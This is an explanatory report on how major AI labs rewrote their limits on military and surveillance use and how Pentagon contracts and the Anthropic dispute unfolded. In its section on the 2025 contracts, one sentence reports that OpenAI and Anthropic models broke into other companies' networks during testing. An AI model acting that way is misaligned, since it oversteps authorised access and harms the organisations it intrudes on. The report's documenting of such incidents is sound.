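# How OpenAI, Google and other AI labs changed their rules on military and intelligence use

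## 2018 to 2024: Google's pledge, and the end of OpenAI's military ban

At the start of 2024, the best-known American AI companies all had public limits on military use of their models. By the end of 2026, several had contracts that put those models on the classified networks of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). These networks are closed government computer systems for secret work, and outsiders, including suppliers, normally cannot see how anyone uses a model there. The main companies this report covers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Google, which makes Gemini, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Meta, which makes the Llama models, has a smaller role.

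Most of the argument has been about weapons and the surveillance of Americans. On surveillance, the practical questions are what each company still forbids and whether anyone could enforce those limits against the company or the government. The answers depend a good deal on where the company wrote the limits down.

### Principles, usage policies and contracts

Google's AI Principles, first issued in 2018, are the main example of a limit set in a public statement of principle. Google wrote them alone and could change them without anyone else's agreement. No customer signed them, and a court was unlikely to enforce them. Any pressure to keep them came from staff and the press, who could make a reversal embarrassing.

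A usage policy is a company's public rules on what customers may do with its models. The company can change these rules, too, without asking anyone. While they last, they have more force than a principle because the company can cut off a customer who breaks them, but only if it notices the breach and is willing to act. Some companies add a safety stack, meaning technical safeguards such as trained refusals and classifiers that detect forbidden requests. These safeguards help only where the company controls how the model runs.

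A contract is harder to change, since both sides normally have to agree, and either side can take a breach to court. In its published account of its 2026 Pentagon deal, for example, OpenAI quoted some of the contract's language and said that running its own safety stack would let it check for breaches. But people outside a deal normally cannot sue over the contract, and they may not be able to read it. The Intercept (2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor the government was releasing the contract itself.

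A contract can also leave the limits to the government. If it permits any lawful use, the supplier adds no restrictions beyond the law, and the Pentagon makes some of that law itself. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *All Lawful Use* points out that the department can change many of the relevant rules at any time.

### What the law forbids and leaves open

US law protects a U.S. person (broadly, a citizen or permanent resident) from government surveillance much more than it protects a foreigner abroad, but the protection has large gaps. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, which usually means that investigators need a warrant from a judge, based on probable cause. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs wiretapping inside the country for intelligence purposes and requires the government to show a special court probable cause that the target is a foreign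 power or its agent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA)*. Section 702, added to the act later, is looser. It covers foreigners abroad, and the court approves the whole programme for up to a year at a time instead of ruling on each target. The programme also collects Americans' communications with those targets, as Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) explains, and lawmakers of both parties have tried to make agencies get a warrant before searching the results for Americans' data. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues under a certification that the court approved in March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Executive Order 12333, a presidential order, is a separate basis for surveillance that FISA does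 not cover, and Congress sees less of that work. Dianne Feinstein, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in 2013 that the committee received fewer official reports on it, according to EPIC's *Executive Order 12333*. Agencies may also buy personal records from commercial sellers without a warrant.

This last gap matters most for AI. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that law enforcement conducts a search, and generally needs probable cause, when it gets a person's long-term location records from a phone company. Yet data brokers sell the same type of information on millions of Americans to anyone who pays. In ODNI (2022), a later declassified report to the Director of National Intelligence, a panel of advisers explained that agencies treat this data as publicly available, and can buy it, because the public can buy it. Sellers may remove names, but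 buyers can often identify people by combining data sets. The panel warned that such data could extend the government's view into private lives "to levels that may exceed our constitutional traditions", in a passage that CBS News quoted. It also found that the agencies did not know how much data they were buying, what types they were buying, or how they were using it, as Baumohl (2023) noted in *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*.

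Large collections of location pings or browsing records are of little use until somebody sorts them, which used to take analysts' time. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence later said that records that seem harmless individually can raise serious privacy concerns once agencies have many of them and better tools for analysis (ODNI 2024). Language models are one such tool, so a company that forbids only *unlawful* surveillance has probably not forbidden agencies from using its model to analyze purchased data on Americans.

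### Project Maven and Google's pledge

The first big fight over a limit of this sort was about Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which Google supplied AI that analysed video from military drones. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stop, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that dozens resigned in May 2018. Google then said it would not renew the contract, and on 7 June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the AI Principles.

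Pichai called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Most of the text consists of seven broad aims, such as avoiding unfair bias. The limits come after the aims, in a list of four kinds of application that Google said it would not design or deploy:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm, although where the risk was material Google would still go ahead if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed it;
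- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people or directly help to;
- tools that collect or exploit information for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms";
- anything whose purpose goes against "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

In the same post, Google said it would keep working with governments and armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would look for more such work.

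The surveillance item is much weaker than it looks. It rules out only surveillance that breaks internationally accepted norms, and Google did not say which norms it meant or who would judge. Nearly every state spies on foreigners, and often on its own residents, so an agency could argue that a lot of surveillance is accepted practice. Google also did not single out domestic surveillance, in the United States or elsewhere. An agency that had a valid FISA order, or had bought its data from a broker, would have had a fair case that the pledge did not cover its surveillance. The item may not even have stopped Project Maven, which was a project for analyzing surveillance video. The ban on weapons was the stronger obstacle, but its scope depended heavily on how the phrase "principal purpose" was read.

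Enforcement was entirely up to Google. A later copy of Google's *AI Principles* adds "this list may evolve" beneath the four exclusions. Google removed the pledge in February 2025 (EPIC, *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles*, 2025).

### OpenAI rewrites its usage policy

OpenAI's military ban was part of its usage policy, so in theory it applied directly to customers. On 10 January 2024 the company replaced the policy with a version that left out the ban, and did not announce the removal. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* first reported the change and quoted both versions.

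| | Before 10 January 2024 | After |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | No "activity that has high risk of physical harm" | Do not "use our service to harm yourself or others" |
| Weapons | "Weapons development" banned by name | "Develop or use weapons" given as an example of harm |
| Armed forces | "Military and warfare" banned by name | No mention |

OpenAI's removal of its ban on "military and warfare" was easy to miss. In *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, an entry in a public archive of companies' terms, Bai (2024) described the rewrite as a re-sorting of the rules into three lists. Bai wrote that the "universal" list contained the existing restrictions in new wording, but did not mention that the ban was gone.

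OpenAI gave two reasons for the change, which are slightly at odds. Niko Felix, a spokesperson, told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were "both easy to remember and apply", now that ordinary users could build their own versions of ChatGPT. In a second email, Felix said OpenAI also wanted to take on some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools it planned with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The company told The Washington Times (2024) that it had been unclear whether the word "military" in the old policy allowed such projects. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, was blunter at the World Economic Forum, where she said the company had previously had "essentially a blanket prohibition on military", according to NBC San Diego. If her description is fair, OpenAI loosened the rule as well as simplifying it.

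OpenAI told both news outlets that its policy did not allow anyone to use its tools "for communications surveillance". As worded, that covered foreigners as well as Americans, so it was broader than the limits on *domestic* surveillance that later dominated the argument. But the rule that Felix quoted to The Intercept lists weapons, injury, damage to property and breaches of computer security, with nothing on surveillance. In an October 2024 statement on national security work, OpenAI (2024), the company summed up its bans as harming people, destroying property and developing weapons. It again left out surveillance, though it did say its policies prohibited using AI to "infringe on basic rights". These omissions don't mean the limit was repealed, but they suggest it was never very prominent. "Communications surveillance" most naturally means reading messages or listening to calls, so it is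 hard to know whether OpenAI would have applied the limit to purchased location data.

The critics The Intercept consulted were mostly concerned with war. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, thought the timing of the words' removal was notable, given the use of AI in targeting civilians in Gaza. West also called the remaining language vague and questioned how OpenAI would enforce it. Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor at Lancaster University who has studied AI since the 1970s, expected the narrower word "weapons" to leave room for work on military infrastructure, including command and control. Suchman thought it would be disingenuous to help build a warfighting system and claim to have no part in its weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, thought OpenAI had shifted its emphasis from safety to legality by replacing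 an outright ban on military work with a focus on compliance with the law, which permits much warfare.

OpenAI replied that the bans on weapons and injury applied to use by anyone, "including by the military". Felix declined to say whether the rule against harm covered all military use, which left Suchman's point unanswered.

There was already some reason to doubt that OpenAI enforced its old ban. The Intercept had reported in 2023 that OpenAI would not say whether it would do so. In March 2026, Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* relayed a report by Wired that the Pentagon had experimented with OpenAI's models in 2023, while the ban was in force, through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Wired relied on unnamed sources for the experiments, but Microsoft confirmed that the service became available to the US government that year and that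 Microsoft's own terms applied to it. If the report is right, the ban did not keep the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models through a reseller. Fortune (2024) reported that in August 2024 Microsoft also agreed with Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, to offer AI services including GPT-4 to defence and intelligence agencies in classified environments.

### Anthropic, Meta and the Anduril deal

Anthropic left its usage policy in place but wrote exceptions into its contracts with selected government agencies. It said these exceptions allowed "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis". Its examples were work against human traffickers, the detection of secret attempts at sabotage or influence, and warnings of possible military action early enough for diplomacy. At first, the exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a grade on the company's own scale of how dangerous a model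 could be.

Anthropic wrote that all other restrictions remained, including those on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. The announcement did not name domestic surveillance, but this omission probably means little, since the announcement kept every restriction outside foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic's separate page on exceptions to its usage policy also includes domestic surveillance among the remaining restrictions. This interpretation is consistent with Anthropic's refusal in 2026 to drop its restriction on domestic surveillance, which led to its break with the Pentagon.

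The word "foreign" raises a harder problem. An agency analysing messages collected under Section 702 is doing legally authorised foreign intelligence work, but some of those messages belong to Americans. Anthropic's announcement does not address that case. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also allows the company to sign government contracts that "tailor use restrictions" to a customer's mission and legal powers, if it judges the safeguards adequate. The public has no regular way to learn which agency has which exceptions. In November 2024 Anthropic partnered with Palantir to supply Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) cited the partnership as a sign that such deals were spreading.

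Meta had to change its written rules more, because they prohibited using Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" and for espionage, as GZERO Media reported. But Llama is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines, where Meta can't monitor it or switch it off. On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some with ties to the People's Liberation Army, had used Llama for military purposes. CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024) described a quick reaction from US policymakers, some of whom wanted to restrict open models altogether. Meta told Reuters that the Chinese work broke its terms and that it had taken unspecified action against the developers. It also called the matter irrelevant because the model was old.

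Within days, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that the same Llama models were available to US agencies working on defence and national security and to their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril. Another contractor, Scale AI, was adapting Llama for missions such as "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) argued that a global standard for open models would emerge with or without the United States, and that an American one would be better than a Chinese one. Fortune (2024) read the post mainly as an attempt to present Meta's version of open-source AI as the correct one. Clegg asked governments to use AI ethically and in line with international law, but did not mention surveillance or say which of Llama's old restrictions still applied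 to the agencies. These omissions may not have mattered much, since Meta had no practical way to check how the agencies used a model with open weights.

On 4 December 2024, less than eleven months after it dropped the words "military and warfare", OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril to improve defences against drones. ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024) reproduces the press release, in which the companies said they would train models on Anduril's data about drone threats to "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time". They promised "robust oversight" but gave no details. This was close to what Suchman had predicted, because OpenAI still banned developing or using weapons but was now supplying part of a system built to counter them.

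Some OpenAI employees objected the same day on internal forums. They doubted that the company could confine the work to drones and asked what would stop its use against aircraft with people on board, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*, which drew on messages reviewed by The Washington Post. One employee accused the company of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons manufacturer, while others supported the deal. Executives answered that the systems were purely defensive, that democratically elected governments ought to have the best technology, and that authoritarian states would build military AI anyway. Some employees replied that the United States also arms authoritarian allies.

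## 2025: Google drops its pledge, and four labs sign Pentagon contracts

By the end of 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all begun to accept military customers. Google was an outlier among the leading developers because it still had its 2018 list of AI applications it would not pursue, as Tiku and De Vynck noted in the Washington Post report *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*. Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025. An archived copy of the page shows that all four exclusions, including those on weapons and surveillance, were still there on 30 January.

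### From exclusions to due diligence

Google reorganised its principles around three "core tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The second comes closest to setting a limit. Under it, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", as quoted by Quartz. Google also promises testing, monitoring and safeguards against harmful outcomes, but does not mention weapons or surveillance in either promise.

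While weapons were on Google's list of excluded applications, an employee who learned of a weapons project could point to the list, and managers would have had to drop the project or argue that it was not really a weapon. Under the new promise of due diligence, Google must examine a project but may then go ahead with it. To show that Google had broken this promise, a critic would have to show that its oversight was not "appropriate", which is hard to do from outside the company. The reference to users' goals makes this even harder, since the user may be an intelligence agency whose goal is surveillance.

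The old text already had some of this flexibility, but only in its exclusion on "overall harm", which let Google weigh benefits against risks. Google's *Responsible AI*, the blog post that accompanied the change, extended that test to all the company's work. Google said it would also consider whether a project needed "bespoke research and development" or only widely available technology, a factor it had also listed in 2018. It did not explain how much weight it would give this factor. Presumably Google would more readily approve selling an agency the same Gemini that everyone else can buy than building the agency a surveillance tool.

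The change probably made little difference to what Google could sell for use on Americans, because the old surveillance item was weak. But staff and the press lost the one exclusion that named surveillance. Google pointed out in the post that its terms of use still prohibit illegal use of its services, but this does not cover data that agencies buy legally.

### Google's reasons and its critics

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote the post. They argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology, used by billions of people, and that governments and standards bodies had since published frameworks for its safe use. They described a global competition for AI leadership and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights. They said companies and governments that share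 those values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

This is a reasonable argument for working with democratic governments, but the 2018 principles already allowed a good deal of that. Hassabis and Manyika did not mention that Google had dropped its exclusion on surveillance that violates international norms, or explain why democratic leadership required this. A spokesperson declined to answer The Washington Post's specific questions about weapons and surveillance. Hassabis had taken a different position in a 2015 interview, when he said that the terms on which Google bought DeepMind ruled out any military or surveillance use of its technology.

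Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who had worked on emerging technologies at the Pentagon, was more sympathetic. He told the Post that AI was increasingly important to the US military and that it made sense for Google to update its policy "to reflect the new reality".

The privacy group EPIC objected to the new wording, which it called imprecise, and to the timing. Google was loosening its own limits just after President Trump had overturned the Biden administration's executive order on AI safety. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), argued that Google had swapped a "clear and bold commitment" for an "almost meaningless reference to human rights". It cited China's use of facial recognition against Uyghurs as an example of what AI surveillance can do,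 and asked Google to justify the change and spell out its safeguards.

The centre's contrast works well for weapons, which Google had excluded in fairly plain terms. It works less well for the old surveillance item, which was vague from the start. Lilly Irani, a former Google employee who teaches at the University of California, San Diego, told the Post that the 2018 text had also promised respect for international law and human rights, and that the US state had routinely broken those limits. To Irani, the change was a reminder of "the emptiness of Google's promises".

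Current staff objected too, though the objections reported in the press were much smaller in scale than the Maven protest. Several employees posted memes on the company's internal message board, according to a Business Insider report that Kastle FM republished. One showed Pichai searching Google for "how to become weapons contractor?" No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign group of tech workers, linked the change to Google's decision to end its diversity programmes. The group wrote that Fiona Cicconi, Google's head of personnel, had told staff that the company ended the programmes to protect its government contracts. It added that the Pentagon accounts for 90% of the value of government contracts involving AI, and concluded that executives were positioning Google for military work. The group was guessing at the motive, but Google did sign a Pentagon contract five months later.

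Three senators also wrote to Pichai to ask whether Google was already developing surveillance products that violated international norms, and how it planned to uphold its new promises of oversight and due diligence (Senator Markey's office, 2025). They asked Google to commit to consulting workers and affected communities before any work that conflicted with the 2018 principles. The letter set a deadline of 7 March but had no legal force. Google kept the new text and wrote in its next annual report on AI responsibility that the updated principles continued to guide its work (Google, 2026).

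### The July 2025 contracts

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, each worth up to $200 million. The office wanted "agentic AI workflows", meaning software that can carry out multi-step tasks largely by itself (CDAO, 2025). Doug Matty, who led the office, expected to use commercial AI in warfighting and intelligence as well as in ordinary business systems.

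OpenAI's award began in June 2025 as a one-year project, and the Pentagon later extended it to two years. Press accounts differ on its start date and length. The Intercept dated all four agreements to July 2025 and, in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), described OpenAI's as lasting two years. Breaking Defense (2025) had reported OpenAI's award in June, with completion due in July 2026. The Department of Defense's official notice, *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025*, matches Breaking Defense's dates and was published four weeks before the other three awards were announced. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial site's copy of the federal award record, shows a start on 16 June 2025 and an end date that moved from 15 June 2026 to 15 June 2027.

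The length of the other awards is less clear. In the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025*, the Pentagon again estimated completion in July 2026, but Anthropic announced its award as a two-year agreement. Both could be right if the agreement allowed for a second year from the start. (The same notice lists a company called AIQ Phase LLC where one would expect xAI.)

The sums were also smaller than the headlines suggested. The Pentagon committed $1,999,998 to each company at the time of the award, and HigherGov's record for OpenAI still showed a total of about $2 million at the end of March 2026. The contracts mattered more for the access they gave the companies. The Intercept later reported that the prototypes became the basis for the AI tools that the Pentagon now runs on its classified networks.

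OpenAI and the Pentagon described the work differently. In its notice, the Pentagon said OpenAI would address "critical national security challenges in both warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI (2025) wrote instead about administration: better health care for service members and their families, easier access to purchasing data, and cyber defence. It added that all uses "must be consistent with OpenAI's usage policies and guidelines". Those policies were the main public limit on the contract, and OpenAI could change them on its own.

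### What the four companies agreed to do

The Intercept published more details in September 2026 in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. It had obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. All four companies agreed in the documents to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The planned uses ranged from logistics to military intelligence and warfighting. The Pentagon hoped that working closely with the companies would help refine their models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

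All four agreements have an information-sharing clause. The Pentagon could give the companies test data for military uses, briefings on its operations and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would comment on its AI strategy and brief it on how their models performed and where the technology was going. Google also agreed to tell the Pentagon about the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries", in classified and unclassified briefings, and to run seminars on responsible AI.

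Engineers and policy staff from each company were to join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, where participants talk through simulations of real situations. The companies also agreed to forecast risks and think up threats that future models might create. The reason given in the contracts is that the labs know what is coming next and can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise".

Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge who studies machine learning in war, told The Intercept that the documents appeared to be the first to spell out how closely the labs and the Pentagon work together. Goodfriend described engineers "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing", and thought this cast some doubt on the limits the companies say their contracts contain. Some of the cooperation was already public. Anthropic had announced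 in July 2025 that it would fine-tune prototypes on Pentagon data and help forecast hostile uses of AI. Goodfriend's description of the systems goes further than the contract language The Intercept quoted. "Intelligence analysis" can include surveillance, but it covers much else, and an "autonomous system" need not be a weapon. Still, Goodfriend is right that these broad terms allow many uses.

Heidy Khlaaf, by then chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, was more worried about the risk forecasts. Khlaaf considered it a conflict of interest for companies to report on the dangers of their own products, and said their forecasts so far had little evidence behind them and were skewed towards risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing, which made Khlaaf doubt that the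 labs were fit to help design safeguards and prefer independent assessments. The labs know things about their next models that an outside assessor would not, so the Pentagon has good reason to ask them, but the conflict of interest is a bigger problem if the Pentagon has no other source. Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's former Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that defence officials should have been more straightforward about how they work with the four companies to understand how the companies' models are tested.

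The documents do not settle whether the 2025 contracts limited surveillance. Such limits could matter a great deal to Americans because the Pentagon includes the National Security Agency, which carries out much of the surveillance under Section 702 and Executive Order 12333. The Intercept quoted no such limit from the 2025 agreements, but the government had heavily redacted many of the pages, and the redacted text may contain one. The government also withheld descriptions of the work that later amendments added, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from these pages whether the companies' usage policies were binding terms of the 2025 contracts. The documents also include a 2026 amendment that puts OpenAI's models on classified networks, but its section on oversight is entirely redacted.

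### Anthropic turns down surveillance work

In September 2025, a report for the news site Semafor suggested that at least one usage policy had some force. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) cited two unnamed senior officials who said that Anthropic had refused to let contractors working with federal law enforcement use Claude for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. Anthropic's policy limited what the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could do with the model. Anthropic declined to comment.

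The rule was not new. In its August *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic said it had rewritten its section on law enforcement for clarity, without changing what was allowed. It still restricted surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring, and still allowed back-office work and some analysis.

The officials complained that the rules were vague enough for Anthropic to interpret broadly, and worried that it enforced them selectively based on its politics. One also objected that the company was passing moral judgement on how law enforcement agencies do their jobs. The complaint about vagueness has some merit, since the policy did not define "domestic surveillance" in a law enforcement context, but other parts were fairly specific. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* quoted a ban on using Claude to "target or track a person's physical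 location, emotional state, or communication without their consent". The charge of political bias has less support, as Albergotti gave no example of Anthropic allowing one agency something it had refused another for political reasons. However, the company's unpublished exceptions for selected agencies make the charge hard to rule out.

Albergotti compared Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's, which prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals" and so implied that monitoring was acceptable if the law authorised it. The two wordings could give different results for purchased data. If an agency buys phone locations from a broker and uses a model to track someone, it can argue under OpenAI's rule that the monitoring is authorised because the law allows it. Under Anthropic's rule, the agency would need the person's consent. It might argue that the person consented by accepting an app's terms,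 but that argument is weaker.

Albergotti thought the dispute raised a difficult question about how much control a supplier should have over software it has sold to the government. An agency that buys Microsoft Office does not have to worry whether it may use Excel to track weapons. Gizmodo was more sympathetic to Anthropic and suggested that the officials' annoyance mostly showed how much domestic surveillance the government was doing.

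Anthropic could refuse partly because some of the contractors had no alternative. In some cases, the officials said, Claude was the only top-tier model cleared for top-secret work. Albergotti thought the quality of Anthropic's models was protecting the company for the time being, but that its politics could eventually hurt its government business.

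## January to March 2026: Anthropic refuses "any lawful use" and OpenAI signs

In 2025 the labs could still say that their usage policies applied to the Pentagon. In Department of War (2026), a strategy memo dated 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

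Hegseth's reasons were mostly about speed. He described military AI as a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and he set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Senator Warner's office (2026) complained in a March letter that the strategy was "conspicuously silent" on governance.

*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) suggests that the order's phrase about usage policy constraints could cover technical safeguards such as trained refusals as well as contract terms, because these safeguards can also stop a model from doing lawful military work. Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, added that the government's civilian purchasing agency had since proposed a similar rule for its own contracts.

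### Anthropic's two red lines

The memo put the Pentagon in direct conflict with Anthropic, whose Claude was already running on classified networks. Relations had been worsening since early January, when US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. According to Fortune (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said on a podcast that Anthropic asked Palantir afterwards about the use of its AI. Michael said it was a shock to discover how much the Pentagon relied on Anthropic.

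On 24 February Hegseth summoned Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to drop the company's limits, according to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*. The Pentagon then sent new contract language, which Anthropic said made "virtually no progress" on its concerns (ClickOrlando, 2026).

Amodei refused "any lawful use" on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) named two uses that Anthropic would not allow, whatever the customer wanted: mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that Anthropic's Pentagon contracts had never included either. He objected to surveillance on principle, but he objected to the weapons because he considered current models too unreliable to run them, so that objection could lapse as models improve.

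Anthropic's argument about surveillance starts from purchased data, such as records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations. AI can assemble these scattered records into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", automatically and for many people. Amodei thought this was legal only because the law had not caught up with the technology. If he is right, a promise to obey the law would not prevent such surveillance, which is why Anthropic would not accept "any lawful use" as a substitute for its own limit.

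Amodei said the Pentagon had threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards. He called the threats contradictory because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated Claude as essential to it.

### The Pentagon's answer

The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that it wanted to do either of the things Anthropic feared. He said it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans (which is illegal)" and did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. Common Dreams quoted him describing the Pentagon's request to use Claude for all lawful purposes as "simple, commonsense" and saying that it would stop Anthropic from jeopardising critical operations.

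Michael also made a broader argument about who should decide. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying "You can't have an AI company sell AI to the Department of War" and then not let it do "Department of War things". His argument has considerable merit. Anthropic is not elected, unlike the president and Congress. A commander who relies on a model during an operation also needs to know that the supplier won't withdraw it over a policy disagreement. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Even Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a frequent critic of military AI, told The Intercept that it was worrying for corporations to make decisions in warfare that are the state's responsibility.

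The Pentagon's claim that mass surveillance is illegal is less convincing, because it depends on what counts as surveillance. The New York Times, quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, reported that Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency (NSA) use Claude on classified material collected under FISA, but wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on unclassified commercial data about Americans. Michael wanted the company to allow bulk collection and analysis of such data, including locations and browsing records. The Atlantic gave a similar account, summarised by Understanding AI, in which the Pentagon first qualified its promises with phrases like "as appropriate" and eventually dropped those qualifiers, but still wanted to analyse bulk data.

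Michael disputed the emphasis, saying Anthropic's wording would have stopped Pentagon employees from searching LinkedIn or using public databases to recruit. A badly drafted ban could have that effect, but a ban on analysing bulk commercial data about Americans wouldn't have to. According to Pirate Wires, Michael also accused Anthropic of leaking the talks to recruit OpenAI's researchers and win over customers who oppose Trump.

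Some of Anthropic's supporters thought its limits were too vague. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, backed the company against the government but pointed out that "mass surveillance" is not a term in US surveillance law. Cameras that match every visitor to the Pentagon against images of known terrorists are arguably mass surveillance, and they are legal. Wittes also asked whether Anthropic objected only to collecting data or also to analysing it. He suggested banning only the covert, bulk collection of any type of data on Americans, and leaving the government free to analyse what it has lawfully acquired. That would be clearer, but it would abandon much of Amodei's argument, because the danger he described comes from analysing data that agencies can already buy.

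The line also does not protect foreigners abroad. Amodei expressly supported lawful foreign intelligence work, and US law permits mass surveillance of foreigners in their own countries, as Astral Codex Ten noted. It does not fully protect Americans either, because the FISA material that Anthropic was willing to let the NSA analyse includes some messages Americans sent to foreign targets.

### The designation of 27 February

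At 3:47 p.m. on Friday 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, which can bar it from federal contracts. He said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told Understanding AI that this restriction was far broader than the law allowed, and that he could find no earlier use of the statute he expected the Pentagon to invoke.

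The Pentagon had still not sent Anthropic a formal notice of the announced designation by the evening of 2 March, according to Axios' *Scoop*. This may be why some accounts date the designation to March. By 10 March there were two designations under separate statutes, Tillipman wrote, and Anthropic had sued over the first.

### OpenAI's clause of 28 February

Michael had called Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 25 February, and the two sides drafted a rough framework within a day. Altman announced a deal a few hours after Hegseth's declaration. He said the Pentagon had agreed to the same two limits it had just refused Anthropic. The next day OpenAI published what it called the relevant language of the deal, along with three red lines: its technology would not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions.

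The published clause begins by letting the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". This permission excludes only uses that are already illegal. It leaves open the analysis of purchased data, because buying the data is legal. In *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026), Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said that buying huge amounts of data and letting AI analyse it could amount to mass surveillance. OpenAI would answer that later sentences narrow the permission, but Astral Codex Ten doubted that they automatically override it.

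Next, any handling of "private information" for intelligence must comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and Pentagon directives "requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose". On its face, this stops an analyst from going through Americans' private records without any foreign intelligence purpose. But the Pentagon already had to follow these rules. Understanding AI pointed out that the laws named in the clause were in force before 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that the government was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. Executive Order 12333 also allows collection abroad that incidentally picks up Americans' messages. And it isn't clear that data anyone can buy counts as private.

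The most important sentence says the system "shall not be used for unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", and adds "as consistent with these authorities". It would presumably rule out a programme that monitored Americans without any limits. Transformer argued that almost any constraint could take a programme outside the ban, and that the last phrase ties the ban to the same laws the government relies on when it buys data. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that in practice the system could not collect or analyse Americans' data "in a bulk, open-ended, or generalized way". Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thought these modifiers still fell short of a complete ban.

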